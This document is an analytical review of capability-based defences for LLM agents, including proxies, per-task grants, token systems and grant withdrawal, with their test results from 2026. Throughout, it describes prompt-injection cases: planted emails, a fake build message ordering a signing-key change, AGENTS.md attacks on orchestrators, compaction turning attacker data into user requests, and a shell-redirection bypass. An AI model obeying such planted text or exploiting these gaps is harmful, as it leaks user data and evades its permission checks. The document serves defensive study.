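Karp wants an ordinary program, the APE, to hold an agent's secrets, including those needed to delegate or revoke a permission. The APE is a proxy between the agent and everything else. The agent can write a reply to Cal but can't send it, so it passes the reply to the APE, which checks Dana's policy and sends the message with the real credential only if the policy permits. In the strictest version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the APE. Karp also wants the APE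 to keep a record of which data Dana considers private and, in a more advanced version, to manage the agent's long-term memory.

CapSeal's broker works similarly for web requests and remote commands, but Karp's proxy would also cover conversations between agents. This would affect the workarounds for blocked delegation, which Karp also warns about in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*. An agent behind the proxy has no credentials to share, though it could still relay requests for another agent. The proxy would carry those messages and could refuse them.

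### Granting a power and judging its use

Nagra thought the proxy might break a basic rule of capability design, which is that the system decides what a program may do when someone grants the program a capability. Karp's proxy seemed to decide afterwards, by looking at each message. Nagra wrote that "we are already lost" if the system has to work out from a message alone whether it is acceptable.

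Nagra drew a comparison with a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a website. Such a filter might look for `<script`, a sign that someone is trying to insert a program into a page. An attacker can encode the text differently to avoid detection, and an innocent request may contain the same characters. The filter also has no information about what the website will do with the request, so a dangerous one can look normal.

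Karp asked how the proxy differed from a membrane, which also controls what passes through it. Nagra agreed that a proxy can be a membrane and admitted he struggled to explain the difference. Karp then distinguished filtering permissions, where the proxy gives the agent a set of capabilities and acts as their caretaker, from filtering data, where it has to evaluate what the agent is sending. He conceded that filtering data is harder once the agent has it.

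This distinction settles much of the dispute, though the timing of a check matters less than Nagra suggested. A caretaker also checks, when the agent uses a capability, whether the owner has revoked it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft that Karp also edited, Bucci and Lu argue for checking authority when an action runs because a grant may have been revoked since it was made. The information each check relies on matters more than its timing, as the reply to Cal shows.

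| Question for the proxy | Source of the answer | What planted text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's permission to reply still in force? | The proxy's own records | Nothing |
| Is the recipient one of Dana's contacts? | The address in the call and Dana's list | Choose the wrong contact |
| Does the reply reveal anything private? | A judgement about the wording | Reword or encode the secret |

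Nagra's objection is strongest for the last question and doesn't apply to the first. It partly applies to IronCurtain's rule about contacts. The trusted process receives a call to `sendEmail` with a named recipient, so unlike a web filter it can determine which action will follow. But the agent still supplies the recipient as a string, and the process checks whether Dana's general permission covers it, much as Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's licence. Planted text could therefore make the agent send the bank statement to any contact, including one whose account an attacker has taken over.

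Dana's harness could avoid that lookup by granting only a reply to Cal's message. In the same invented notation as before:

```
[reply, off_switch] = make_caretaker(mailbox.reply_to(cal_message))
agent.start(read_only(todays_mail), reply)
```

The agent provides the text of the reply but no address, so the proxy has no recipient to check. This assumes that the harness can determine in advance whom the agent will need to answer. If Dana says "answer anyone who needs an answer today", something has to choose the recipients after reading the mail, and a rule about contacts may be the best limit available.

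### Information without a label

Ben Laurie co-designed Capsicum, which adds capabilities to the FreeBSD operating system. He asked how the proxy would know that the agent was trying to send private data. Karp replied that companies already handle this by marking documents, and that he had seen plenty marked "IBM Confidential". Laurie was concerned that the agent would share information extracted from such a document without including the document or its mark.

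Suppose the bank statement is marked private. The proxy can easily stop the agent from attaching the file. But the agent might write to Cal, "Dana can afford to pay twice your price." That sentence contains no account number or phrase from the statement, but it reveals what Dana would least want a supplier to know.

Karp answered, "I didn't say it was going to be easy," and said he could envision a number of strategies, but didn't describe any. His main point was that there is no hope if agents talk directly to each other. That is a sound argument for having a proxy, since a check needs somewhere to run, but it leaves open how the check would recognise the sentence about Dana's finances.

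According to Bucci and colleagues, HP had experimented with a system called Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, which warned employees when a delegation broke company policy and let them justify an exception instead of blocking them. That works when the person giving the reason understands it and can be held accountable for it, but a misled mail agent could write a plausible justification for its reply as easily as it wrote the reply.

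Provos had also run into Laurie's problem. IronCurtain's website lists taint tracking as an idea to explore, but according to the site, data becomes extremely difficult to trace once a model has summarised or restructured it. IronCurtain doesn't inspect the content of outgoing data, according to the project notes. Provos plans to have a model check that outgoing text is intelligible, which might catch an encoded account number but would let through the plain sentence to Cal.

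Labels like those in FIDES can enforce Karp's marks without tracing individual facts, by treating everything the agent writes after reading the statement as private. This prevents Laurie's leak if the statement has the right mark and no other channel is open. But the agent then can't answer Cal, even about the delivery date, unless Dana approves the message or the agent restarts with an empty context. Laurie is right about any proxy that lets the agent read the statement and then write freely to Cal.

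Vinícius dos Santos Oliveira, another member, suggested looking at types for privacy, which the computer scientist Benjamin Pierce had discussed in a 2012 talk. Pierce's example was a hospital that lets researchers query its records. Removing names or publishing only summaries can still leave patients exposed, and having a trusted person approve every query doesn't scale. Oliveira compared that person to a user facing an agent's approval prompts. Pierce presented a type system that accepts only queries that protect patients. This approach suits a mail agent that counts invoices or adds up amounts better than one that writes prose to Cal, because a checker can analyse a calculation much more easily than the meaning of a sentence.

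### A hundred keys on one keychain

Rob Meijer, who had written MinorFs, a set of Linux file systems that give individual programs private storage, was considering adding MCP to the software for his least-authority language. IronCurtain made him wonder whether there was any point. He wrote in Nagra's thread that designers replace one master key with a hundred separate keys, then put them all on one keychain and hand it to the person they didn't trust with the master key. He asked whether least authority was possible with "a single-mind" at the root.

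Karp replied that the keys should go to a powerbox, which Dana does trust. Dana could then split it into one powerbox per agent, each holding only that agent's keys.

Moving the keys into a powerbox keeps planted text from stealing them, but it doesn't answer Meijer by itself, because an agent that can use any key through the powerbox has nearly the same authority as one that holds them all. Suppose Dana's agent has four separate grants: to read today's mail, read bank statements, reply to Cal and pay invoices. Each grant is far narrower than a password, and Dana can revoke the payment grant without affecting the others. But planted text in one message can lead the agent to read a statement and put the figures in its reply to Cal.

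Karp's division into separate agents addresses this. One agent could read bank statements and report only to Dana, while another reads Cal's messages and replies to him. The second agent has no statement to leak, even if Cal's message misleads it completely. Both can run on the same language model, because the "mind" in Meijer's objection is the context, and each agent has its own. CapScope, a system from later in 2026, also relies on separate grants.

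The separation holds only if little information passes between the agents. If the first agent sends the second a free-text summary of Dana's finances, the figures are back in the context that writes to Cal. Planted text from Cal can also reach the first agent in a request, as it did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment. Some jobs can't be divided cleanly between agents. If Dana wants the agent to negotiate with Cal based on last month's payments, one context needs both the figures and the reply, and Meijer's objection applies again.

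IronCurtain's original design was open to the same criticism because a single constitution governed every task. Provos planned to derive a narrower policy for each task. For example, an agent sorting a documents folder could list and move files and create folders, but not use email or the web. The project notes also describe "personas", each with its own policy, workspace and memory. Dana could have one for bookkeeping and another for correspondence, which comes close to Karp's answer as long as Dana remembers to use the right persona.

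### Telling the model to distrust what it reads

On 11 March, in *Protecting yourself from your AI* (Karp, 2026), Karp proposed the much simpler measure of telling an AI assistant to treat material from the web as untrusted or for reference only. He wrote that the two assistants he used, Perplexity and Copilot, both let him do this. They might still do bad things, he added, but at least not because "some random website" had told them to.

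Miller replied that models can claim to follow such an instruction but "cannot help it", because the vulnerability is inherent in how they work. He wrote that by the time someone fixes it, the result will no longer be a language model. Laurie added that Karp's instruction is just one more prompt, and saw no plausible set of training examples that would teach a model to tell its user's words from a website's.

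Karp accepted this but said that without the instruction, the models would definitely treat data as prompts. Joshua Corbin, who runs an agent inside operating-system sandboxes, called such instructions "output coloring" and wrote that they were "not even partially sufficient" as confinement, but defended them as a second layer. The sandbox sets the hard limits, and the instructions keep the agent from constantly running into them. Corbin compared this to shutting a computer down properly instead of pulling the plug, even though engineers build systems to survive a sudden loss of power.

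For Dana's agent, these positions apply to different attackers. An instruction to distrust email may well stop crude planted text, and newer models resist most of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, so Laurie's doubt about training is too sweeping if it means that training can't help. Nasr and colleagues' results support Miller and Laurie when the attacker keeps revising the attack. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* likewise says that instructions help shape an agent's behaviour but do not enforce access.

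Corbin also found that the instructions may work too well. The agent didn't reliably read recent code changes and add the developer's "TODO" comments to its own task list, as Corbin wanted. Corbin suspected output coloring was the cause but hadn't investigated closely, so this is only an anecdote. As in Willison's to-do list example, the user wants text from a tool to decide what the agent does next. An agent that has learned to ignore requests in email may also ignore the colleague's request that Dana wanted it to handle.

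Meijer himself attacked an unknown agent that was bombarding his server with requests. He changed the server's error messages to redirect the agent to a file of instructions. The agent sent him a WhatsApp message, and the requests stopped soon afterwards. He called his success pure luck, since he didn't know which model or software he was attacking and his other attempts had failed.

Meijer recommended taking away an agent's other tools while it reads outside material. Like Debenedetti and colleagues, he warned that a planted instruction can stay in the context and take effect once the tools return. For example, it could cause Dana's agent to finish its current task and then copy every later message to a stranger's phone number. He saw two ways to prevent this, a very rigid workflow or separate contexts. Separate contexts cost more because the agent can't reuse text the model has already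 processed.

A new context won't help if the planted instruction has reached the agent's long-term memory. According to its project notes, IronCurtain exempts the memory tools from the compiled policy, so its trusted process would not apply Dana's rules when the agent saved the instruction. Karp's more advanced proxy would manage that memory, but to keep the instruction out it would have to either recognise it by its wording or refuse to save anything the agent wrote after reading a stranger's mail.

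## June to November 2026: testing grants for each task and each agent

Karp and Provos both wanted ordinary software to check an agent's actions before they take effect. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic examined whether toolkits for building agents already do this. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. By default, none of them checks whether a particular call is allowed.

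### Showing a tool and authorizing its use

All of these toolkits let a developer choose which tools the model can see. When the model proposes a call, LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit also has a list of permitted actions and can use a restricted key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies. An account number in the right format is accepted even if it belongs to a thief.

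Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with LangChain and a simulated shop. LangChain ran a tool call from a fixed model output, which changed the shop's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate, a checker written for the study, blocked the same call because the operator's list of approved accounts contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate can also cap payments and block repeated ones, and it denies every call to a tool its policy doesn't list. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even when the operator is first writing it, because text that can corrupt a call could also corrupt the policy.

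The audit covers defaults, and developers can add their own approval steps or checks. Stripe may also do more on its servers, which the audit did not cover. How much the gap matters also depends on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, where the planted request looked like a necessary part of the user's task, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call 60% of the time on average, and flagship models 19%.

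ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that had 40 attempts and saw the reason for each refusal. The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment with the amount "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than a limit.

A fixed list of accounts suits a shop with one payout account. An assistant that pays different bills every week would need a new entry for each payee, so several research teams have tried to derive the list from the user's request.

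### Progent and the shared policy

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes also allowing the tools that read mail and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

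Progent applies the last change automatically because it only removes permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ needs no approval when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this for every possible argument. Any other change needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose sending email to a stranger, the solver detects that the new policy would allow more than the old one. Only 6% of policy updates in the team's tests needed approval.

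On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. But in these runs the team automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user, so the result reflects the policy-writing model's judgement more than the solver's guarantee. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the initial policy stayed fixed, and none succeeded when a person reviewed every policy and expansion.

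*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written policies are error-prone and that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver can recognise a bad expansion. That may be hard, because the legitimate request for Slack access and the attacker's request for email access both arrive in emails.

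In Progent's test with several agents, a coordinator and six specialists shared one policy, which therefore had to allow everything that any of them needed. Shi and colleagues tested only this shared policy, though they write that developers can give each agent its own.

### CapScope and the signing key

CapScope, a system Bouras and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each agent its own grants. In their main example, a developer asks for a login module's failing tests to be fixed. An orchestrator delegates running the tests to one sub-agent, the runner, and editing the code to another, the patcher.

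An attacker has altered a file that the tests use. When the runner executes the tests, the output includes what looks like an automatic build-system message. It says that a signing key has changed and that the agent should write the new key into `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. A list of forbidden actions is unlikely to catch this edit, because the target is an ordinary source file and the repair requires editing source files.

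CapScope handles the task in three stages.

**Minting** creates the task's authority. Before any agent reads a file or runs a command, a separate model call uses the developer's request and the project's file names, but not the files' contents, to predict what the whole task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and sets it as the upper limit on the task's authority. If the user later approves something extra, CapScope records that as a new minting.

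**Derivation** gives a sub-agent its share. The orchestrator asks for certain grants on the sub-agent's behalf. The harness adds any that the role obviously needs, then discards everything that exceeds the ceiling. Each grant consists of an effect (read, write or execute) and a test φ that accepts or rejects arguments, such as "the path is inside `src/`". A requested grant with test φ′ fits under one in the ceiling if both have the same effect and

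φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every argument a.

In the example, the result is roughly this:

```
ceiling = { read: project/, write: src/, run: pytest, mypy src/ }
runner  = { read: tests/,                run: pytest }
```

**Invocation** is the check before each call, when the harness looks only at the grants of the agent that proposed it. The runner may read the tests and run them with `pytest`, so the planted message enters its context. If the runner then tries to write to `keys.py`, the harness refuses because the runner has no write grants. A policy shared by all the agents would allow the write, since the patcher needs to edit files in `src/`.

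The runner can still include the request in its report. If the orchestrator acts on it and tells the patcher to change the key, a patcher that may write anywhere in `src/` can do so. Peters-Gill and colleagues had demonstrated the same route from one agent's data to another's instructions. A capability for only the file with the bug would prevent the change, provided the orchestrator requests such a narrow grant.

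CapScope splits a compound command into parts and checks each one, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't allow `pytest && something-else`. But `pytest` itself runs code from the project, and that code could change the key without another tool call. Bouras and colleagues therefore say CapScope still needs an operating-system sandbox around it.

### What happened in 300 runs

The team tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. The signing-key attack was an illustration. In the tests, the planted text asked an agent to run one of the project's utilities or write to one of its files, which would leave a marker on the disk. The team put this text in five places: the README, a file of agent instructions called `AGENTS.md`, a "skill" file with a reusable prompt, a source comment and the test output. They ran every combination three times under each of four conditions, always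 with the model qwen3.5-flash and the same division of work among agents.

| Condition | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project actions. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where CapScope stopped far more attacks than the shared task policy and completed the same number of repairs, so its security didn't come from doing less work. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness stopped it in all but three of those 34.

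Those three attacks all came through `AGENTS.md`, which is normally read by the orchestrator, the same agent that requests the sub-agents' grants. The paper gives two ways such attacks get through. A grant may be wider than the job requires, such as a whole directory when the sub-agent needs one file. Planted text may also influence how the orchestrator describes a job, so that the sub-agent receives the grant the attacker wants. Derivation allows this as long as the grant is within the ceiling. Attacks succeeded in three of the 15 runs with `AGENTS.md`, and that 20% rate is a better guide to the risk from text that reaches the orchestrator than the overall rate of 4%.

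Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the ceiling left out the permission to edit source code. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit, but it never reached an agent that could make it. The remaining three ended with passing tests but ran out of time, which counted as failure.

Most of the extra time probably came from the model's behaviour after a refusal, since the check itself is simple. The model proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those it did so repeatedly. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean. The median was 208 seconds. In normal use, a person could end the retries by rejecting the first request, but the team disabled approvals and did not measure this.

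Five small repairs with one model are a narrow basis for judging the design. Predicting which files are needed is much easier for fixing one wrong comparison than for restructuring a large program, so bigger jobs would probably need broader ceilings or more approvals. The model that predicts the ceiling also reads file names, which an outside contributor can choose. The team did not test file names with instructions hidden in them.

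### AgentCap's signed tokens

CapScope keeps its grants in a table inside the harness. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, instead issue a signed token for each approved request, which a separate gateway checks before the tool runs. A shortened rule from their banking policy shows what a token can limit:

```
grant send_money {
  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
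}
```

The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. It then has 30 seconds to make one payment. The last line requires trusted context, such as the user's request, to support the recipient, so an account number that appears only in a stranger's message is not enough. PACT applies a similar rule to sensitive arguments.

Each token also names the agent and session it belongs to, so a copy is useless elsewhere. CapSeal's handles have the same protection, but AgentCap also lets an agent delegate. With primes marking the new token's values, the conditions are

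action′ = action, resource′ = resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth,

where depth is the number of further delegations allowed. A supervisor can therefore give a worker less time or fewer calls, but not a smaller part of the resource. In the earlier invoice example, an assistant with a token for the Invoices folder could not derive one for the November subfolder. The sub-agent would have to request that from AgentCap's policy engine, if the policy had a suitable rule. This is a limited form of attenuation compared with macaroons or certificates.

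AgentCap also reduces an agent's trust score after every denial. By default, an agent starts at 0.8 and each denial multiplies its score by 0.7. After two denials the agent can no longer change anything, and after three, AgentCap isolates it. Normal outcomes restore trust slowly. The full banking rule requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so by the paper's formula a single mistaken denial would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions.

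The team tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with one run for each setting.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

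Some of the remaining attacks only changed what the agent told the user, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field that the policy's writers had forgotten to mark as untrusted.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent's model-written rules often permitted only the values the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls. They wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, based on the tools and on descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. The comparison is still partly between hand-written and automatic policies, because the researchers knew what users would ask for, while Progent's model had to work from each request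 as it came.

Hand-written rules can also be too narrow. AgentCap includes a program that checks a whole policy before use. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could use the tool for deleting customers, because the tool's prerequisites conflicted with another rule. The benchmarks didn't test delegation, but the team did in small constructed scenarios, where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge a delegated grant or use it in another session.

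### Withdrawing a grant when the job is done

A 30-second limit suits a payment, but nobody can predict how long an agent will need a source file. CapScope's grants last for the agent's whole session, and an MCP client normally accumulates scopes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a coding agent's temporary grant when the part of the job that required it ends.

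In the paper's example, an agent must add a timeout option to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. A contract written beforehand specifies what the agent gets at the start, what it may request later, and what ends each temporary grant.

1. The agent starts with access to the API file and its test.
2. It asks to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract doesn't allow them.
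3. It asks for the serialization file, and PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO removes the handles and rejects any later attempt to use them.

PORTICO relies on events that the agent doesn't control, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, so the agent can't end or extend a grant by claiming to have finished. PORTICO's file tools accept handles instead of arbitrary paths, which makes it closer to a strict capability system than CapScope, where the model still names files with strings.

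Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of a test. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO always blocked it and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, planted text contained instructions for a model to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter a code repository's data or contact a network address. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, which succeeded when grants weren't withdrawn. These tests confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents misuse old grants in practice.

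The drop in completed tasks was clearer. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, PORTICO completed 87% of the runs, compared with 97% for a fixed list of allowed resources. A version that could never add to the initial grants completed only 21%, because many of the tasks had been chosen to require more than those grants. In tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version that never withdrew grants succeeded in all 42. Some grants ended too early, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for a new one.

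PORTICO broke none of its contracts in the main tests, but the same contracts defined what counted as a violation. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file into a contract, PORTICO let the agent access that file.

### When a summary takes the user's place

Any system that derives grants from the user's request must identify which words came from the user. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that this identification can fail in long conversations. When a transcript nears the limit of what a model can read, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a process called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the team recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message.

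Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request and writes a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

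Progent normally writes its initial policy once per session, but the team had modified it to write a new one for each request. They did this because, with a policy based on the first request alone, the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when it got a new policy. A frozen grant is safe from later summaries but of little use when the user moves on to another task. CapScope's frozen ceiling would have the same trade-off in a long session.

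The attack doesn't need an instruction. In one test, the user supplied their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had planted the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policies from the summaries, 290 of 320 (91%) allowed a payment to the attacker's account. With the newer GPT-5.5, 59% did. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed such a payment.

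Better summaries would not solve this. Newer models flagged planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, but they seldom flagged an account presented as ordinary data. The team proved that this weakness is general. Consider a system that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

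p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. If the attacker imitates a real notice perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system must accept the imitation as often as the real notice.

The team's remedy records authorship outside the text. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and preserves the message unchanged. After compaction, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy-writing model receives the complete list of tagged messages in their original order. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. Like Saltzer and Schroeder's extra bit for capabilities in memory, the tag cannot be created by writing the right text.

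In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven attacks succeeded when the policy was based on the summary, and the agent completed nine of the user's tasks. When the policy was based on the tagged messages and the summary was presented as a tool result, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. It completed 27 without compaction, so losing the original transcript still reduced the number of tasks it completed.

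OpenAI has taken a simpler approach in Codex, whose automatic reviewer has attributed summaries to the assistant since October 2026. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle. It worked as well as their tags within a single running program, but failed when the attacker could replay old messages through a file the agent could edit.

Sub-agents raise a similar problem. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's first "user" message is a prompt that its parent agent wrote. If a system derived the sub-agent's grants from that message, it would be treating a model's words as the user's. CapScope's frozen ceiling would limit the damage. Tagging also can't help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice lists, because the user has let the document determine the account.

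### Who writes the grants, and who attacks them

All these systems check calls with ordinary code, so their security depends mostly on what the grants say.

| System | Who writes the grants | Signs that they were too narrow | Signs that they were too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator | None in 10 harmless trials | None in its tests |
| Progent | A model, from the request and later from tool results | Many legitimate calls blocked in AgentCap's comparison | 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded |
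| CapScope | A model sets the ceiling, and the orchestrator requests each share | 2 of 75 repairs lacked a needed permission | 3 of 75 attacks succeeded |
| AgentCap | The researchers, for each type of application | 3 to 7 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks without an attack | Up to 8.6% of attacks succeeded |
| PORTICO | The researcher, for each task | 87% of runs completed, against 97% with a fixed list | Only when the contract was wrong |

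In the last two columns, the figures for overly wide grants are less reliable than those for overly narrow ones, and are probably too low in every row. Somebody notices when a grant is too narrow because the agent stops working, but a grant that is too wide causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. A test with a fixed set of attacks therefore finds only the excess power that those attacks happen to need.

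A company that writes grants by hand for a general assistant doesn't know in advance what employees will ask the assistant to do. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one, and the other studies don't report either measure for their policies. Models can write a grant for every new request at little cost, but they also leave out permissions the agent needs.

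Few of the tests used attacks that adapted to the defence. Bouras and colleagues used fixed planted text, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attacks to future work. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack against Progent in a setting where users make mistakes, and report that Progent still stopped most of the damage. ScopeGate's attacking model learned from refusals. Fei and colleagues devised eight attacks on their own tagging system, such as replaying, reordering and omitting messages. In 608 trials, none got the attacker's text into the input of the model that writes the policy.

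These last two efforts targeted the checking software, which is the easiest part to make reliable. The compaction experiments targeted the text from which a model writes the grants, and their attacks succeeded far more often. CapScope's orchestrator also reads untrusted text before it requests grants for its sub-agents, so an attacker could write an `AGENTS.md` file that makes a broad grant look necessary for the repair. Nobody has yet measured how often that would work.

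## Late 2026: credit for the older work and lessons not yet applied

The systems tested in 2026 give agents narrow grants, pass on smaller ones and sometimes withdraw them. Capability designers had worked out all three steps by the mid-1970s. A reference list is a crude measure of how much a research team drew on that history, but anyone can check it. The table covers eight papers on agent security from 2025 and 2026. The last column counts any work Mark Miller wrote or co-wrote.

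| Paper's system or subject | Dennis and Van Horn (1966) | Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) | Hardy (1988) | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TACIT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PORTICO | No | Yes | No | No |
| AgentCap | No | No | Yes | No |
| CapSeal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Progent (revised version) | No | No | No | No |
| FIDES | No | No | No | No |
| Six design patterns | No | No | No | No |

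Only Bouras and colleagues, who built CapScope, cite all four older sources. Five of the eight papers cite at least one, and they are the only ones with "capability" or "capabilities" in their titles. The sample is small, and a wider one would probably contain a larger share of papers that cite none. The table leaves out Willison's 2023 post and MCP's security guidance because they aren't research papers, but both use Hardy's term "confused deputy".

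### Borrowed, inherited or found again

The five papers in the upper rows credit the older work they draw on. Santos-Grueiro calls PORTICO's mechanism "conventional in spirit" and claims only that its position is new. A PORTICO handle lets the agent act and also determines which options the model sees at its next step. Besides Saltzer and Schroeder, the paper credits a 1989 design for leases, which let a computer keep a copy of a shared file for a limited time. *LACUNA* (2026), which has a model write code for gaps in an existing program, credits object capabilities to Dennis and Van Horn, and to Miller.

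Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao garble the history when they write, citing Hardy, that capabilities were introduced to address confused-deputy failures. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word about eleven years before a customer overwrote Tymshare's billing records, the incident Hardy describes. Hardy claims only, in his subtitle, that such failures are why capabilities "might have been invented". AgentCap and CapSeal also cite macaroons, web tokens from 2014 whose permissions a holder can narrow, so part of the older work reached agent designers through web security rather than operating systems.

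FIDES draws on different earlier work. It cites Dorothy Denning's 1976 model of secure information flow, which orders labels so that a system can work out the right label for any combination of data. It also cites Myers and Liskov's 1997 work on labels for parties that don't trust each other, and a 2014 system that tracked private data through Android phones. These are the right sources for a system that labels data, and the lack of capability references is not an oversight.

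Shi and colleagues place Progent in a third line of work, on policy languages. They cite Binder, a 2002 language for authorization across several computers, Cedar, a recent one for application permissions, and the permission systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Progent nonetheless applies a new policy automatically only if it allows nothing the old one forbade. CapScope uses essentially the same condition when an orchestrator passes a grant to a sub-agent. Bouras and colleagues connect that condition with capability attenuation, while Shi and colleagues present theirs as a safeguard on policy updates.

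Independent rediscovery is the hardest of these to establish, because a missing citation doesn't prove that a designer didn't know the idea. The design-patterns paper recommends replacing the Unix command `find` with a tool that can only search, since `find` can also run code on the files it matches. A capability designer would call this attenuation, but the paper presents it as an example of traditional good practice. Progent uses the phrase "least privilege" without a citation, but that phrase is also widely used by now. Willison's variable names, which let a model direct text it can't read, are a better candidate for rediscovery because his post presents them as a new answer to a new problem, though he already knew Hardy's description of the fault.

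A paper can cite the older work without applying its lessons. CapScope cites all four sources, but its model still specifies files by name. PORTICO, which cites one, has file tools that require handles.

### Names that carry no permission

Hardy's compiler went wrong because it used its own permission to act on a name the customer supplied. In CapScope, the model supplies the name and the harness looks for a grant that covers it. The grants are far narrower than the compiler's permission, so there is much less authority to misuse. But the harness must work out what each name refers to before it can check for a grant, and it can make a mistake at each step.

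For a file, CapScope has to resolve `..` and symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Otherwise a request for `src/../secrets.txt` would seem to stay inside `src/`. Commands are harder to check. The harness rejects any command that inserts another command's output, splits compound commands into parts, and removes redirections, which send a command's output to a file. It then compares what is left with the agent's grants.

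Bouras and colleagues leave redirections to the operating-system sandbox. By the rule they describe, a runner that may only execute tests could submit this:

```
pytest > src/auth/keys.py
```

The check would examine only `pytest` and allow the command. The shell would then overwrite the key file with test output, unless the sandbox prevented it. Miller and Shapiro had used the same Unix syntax to illustrate a safer way to give a program access, in which the shell opens the file and passes on only an open handle. That is safe when the user types the command, but here an agent with no permission to write would choose the file, and the shell would open it with the user's permissions.

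CapScope's limits on reading have a similar gap. An agent that can run commands may also use `grep`, `find` and `ls`, which can inspect files outside its read grant. A runner whose read grant covers only `tests/` could search other folders for a password. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a sandbox wherever secrecy matters.

AgentCap's tokens have the same split. The token for a bank transfer names the resource `bank_account/transfers`, and the agent supplies the recipient as a separate string. AgentCap checks where that string came from only if the policy's author marked it as sensitive. With a capability to pay one particular landlord, the agent would not supply a recipient, so there would be none to check.

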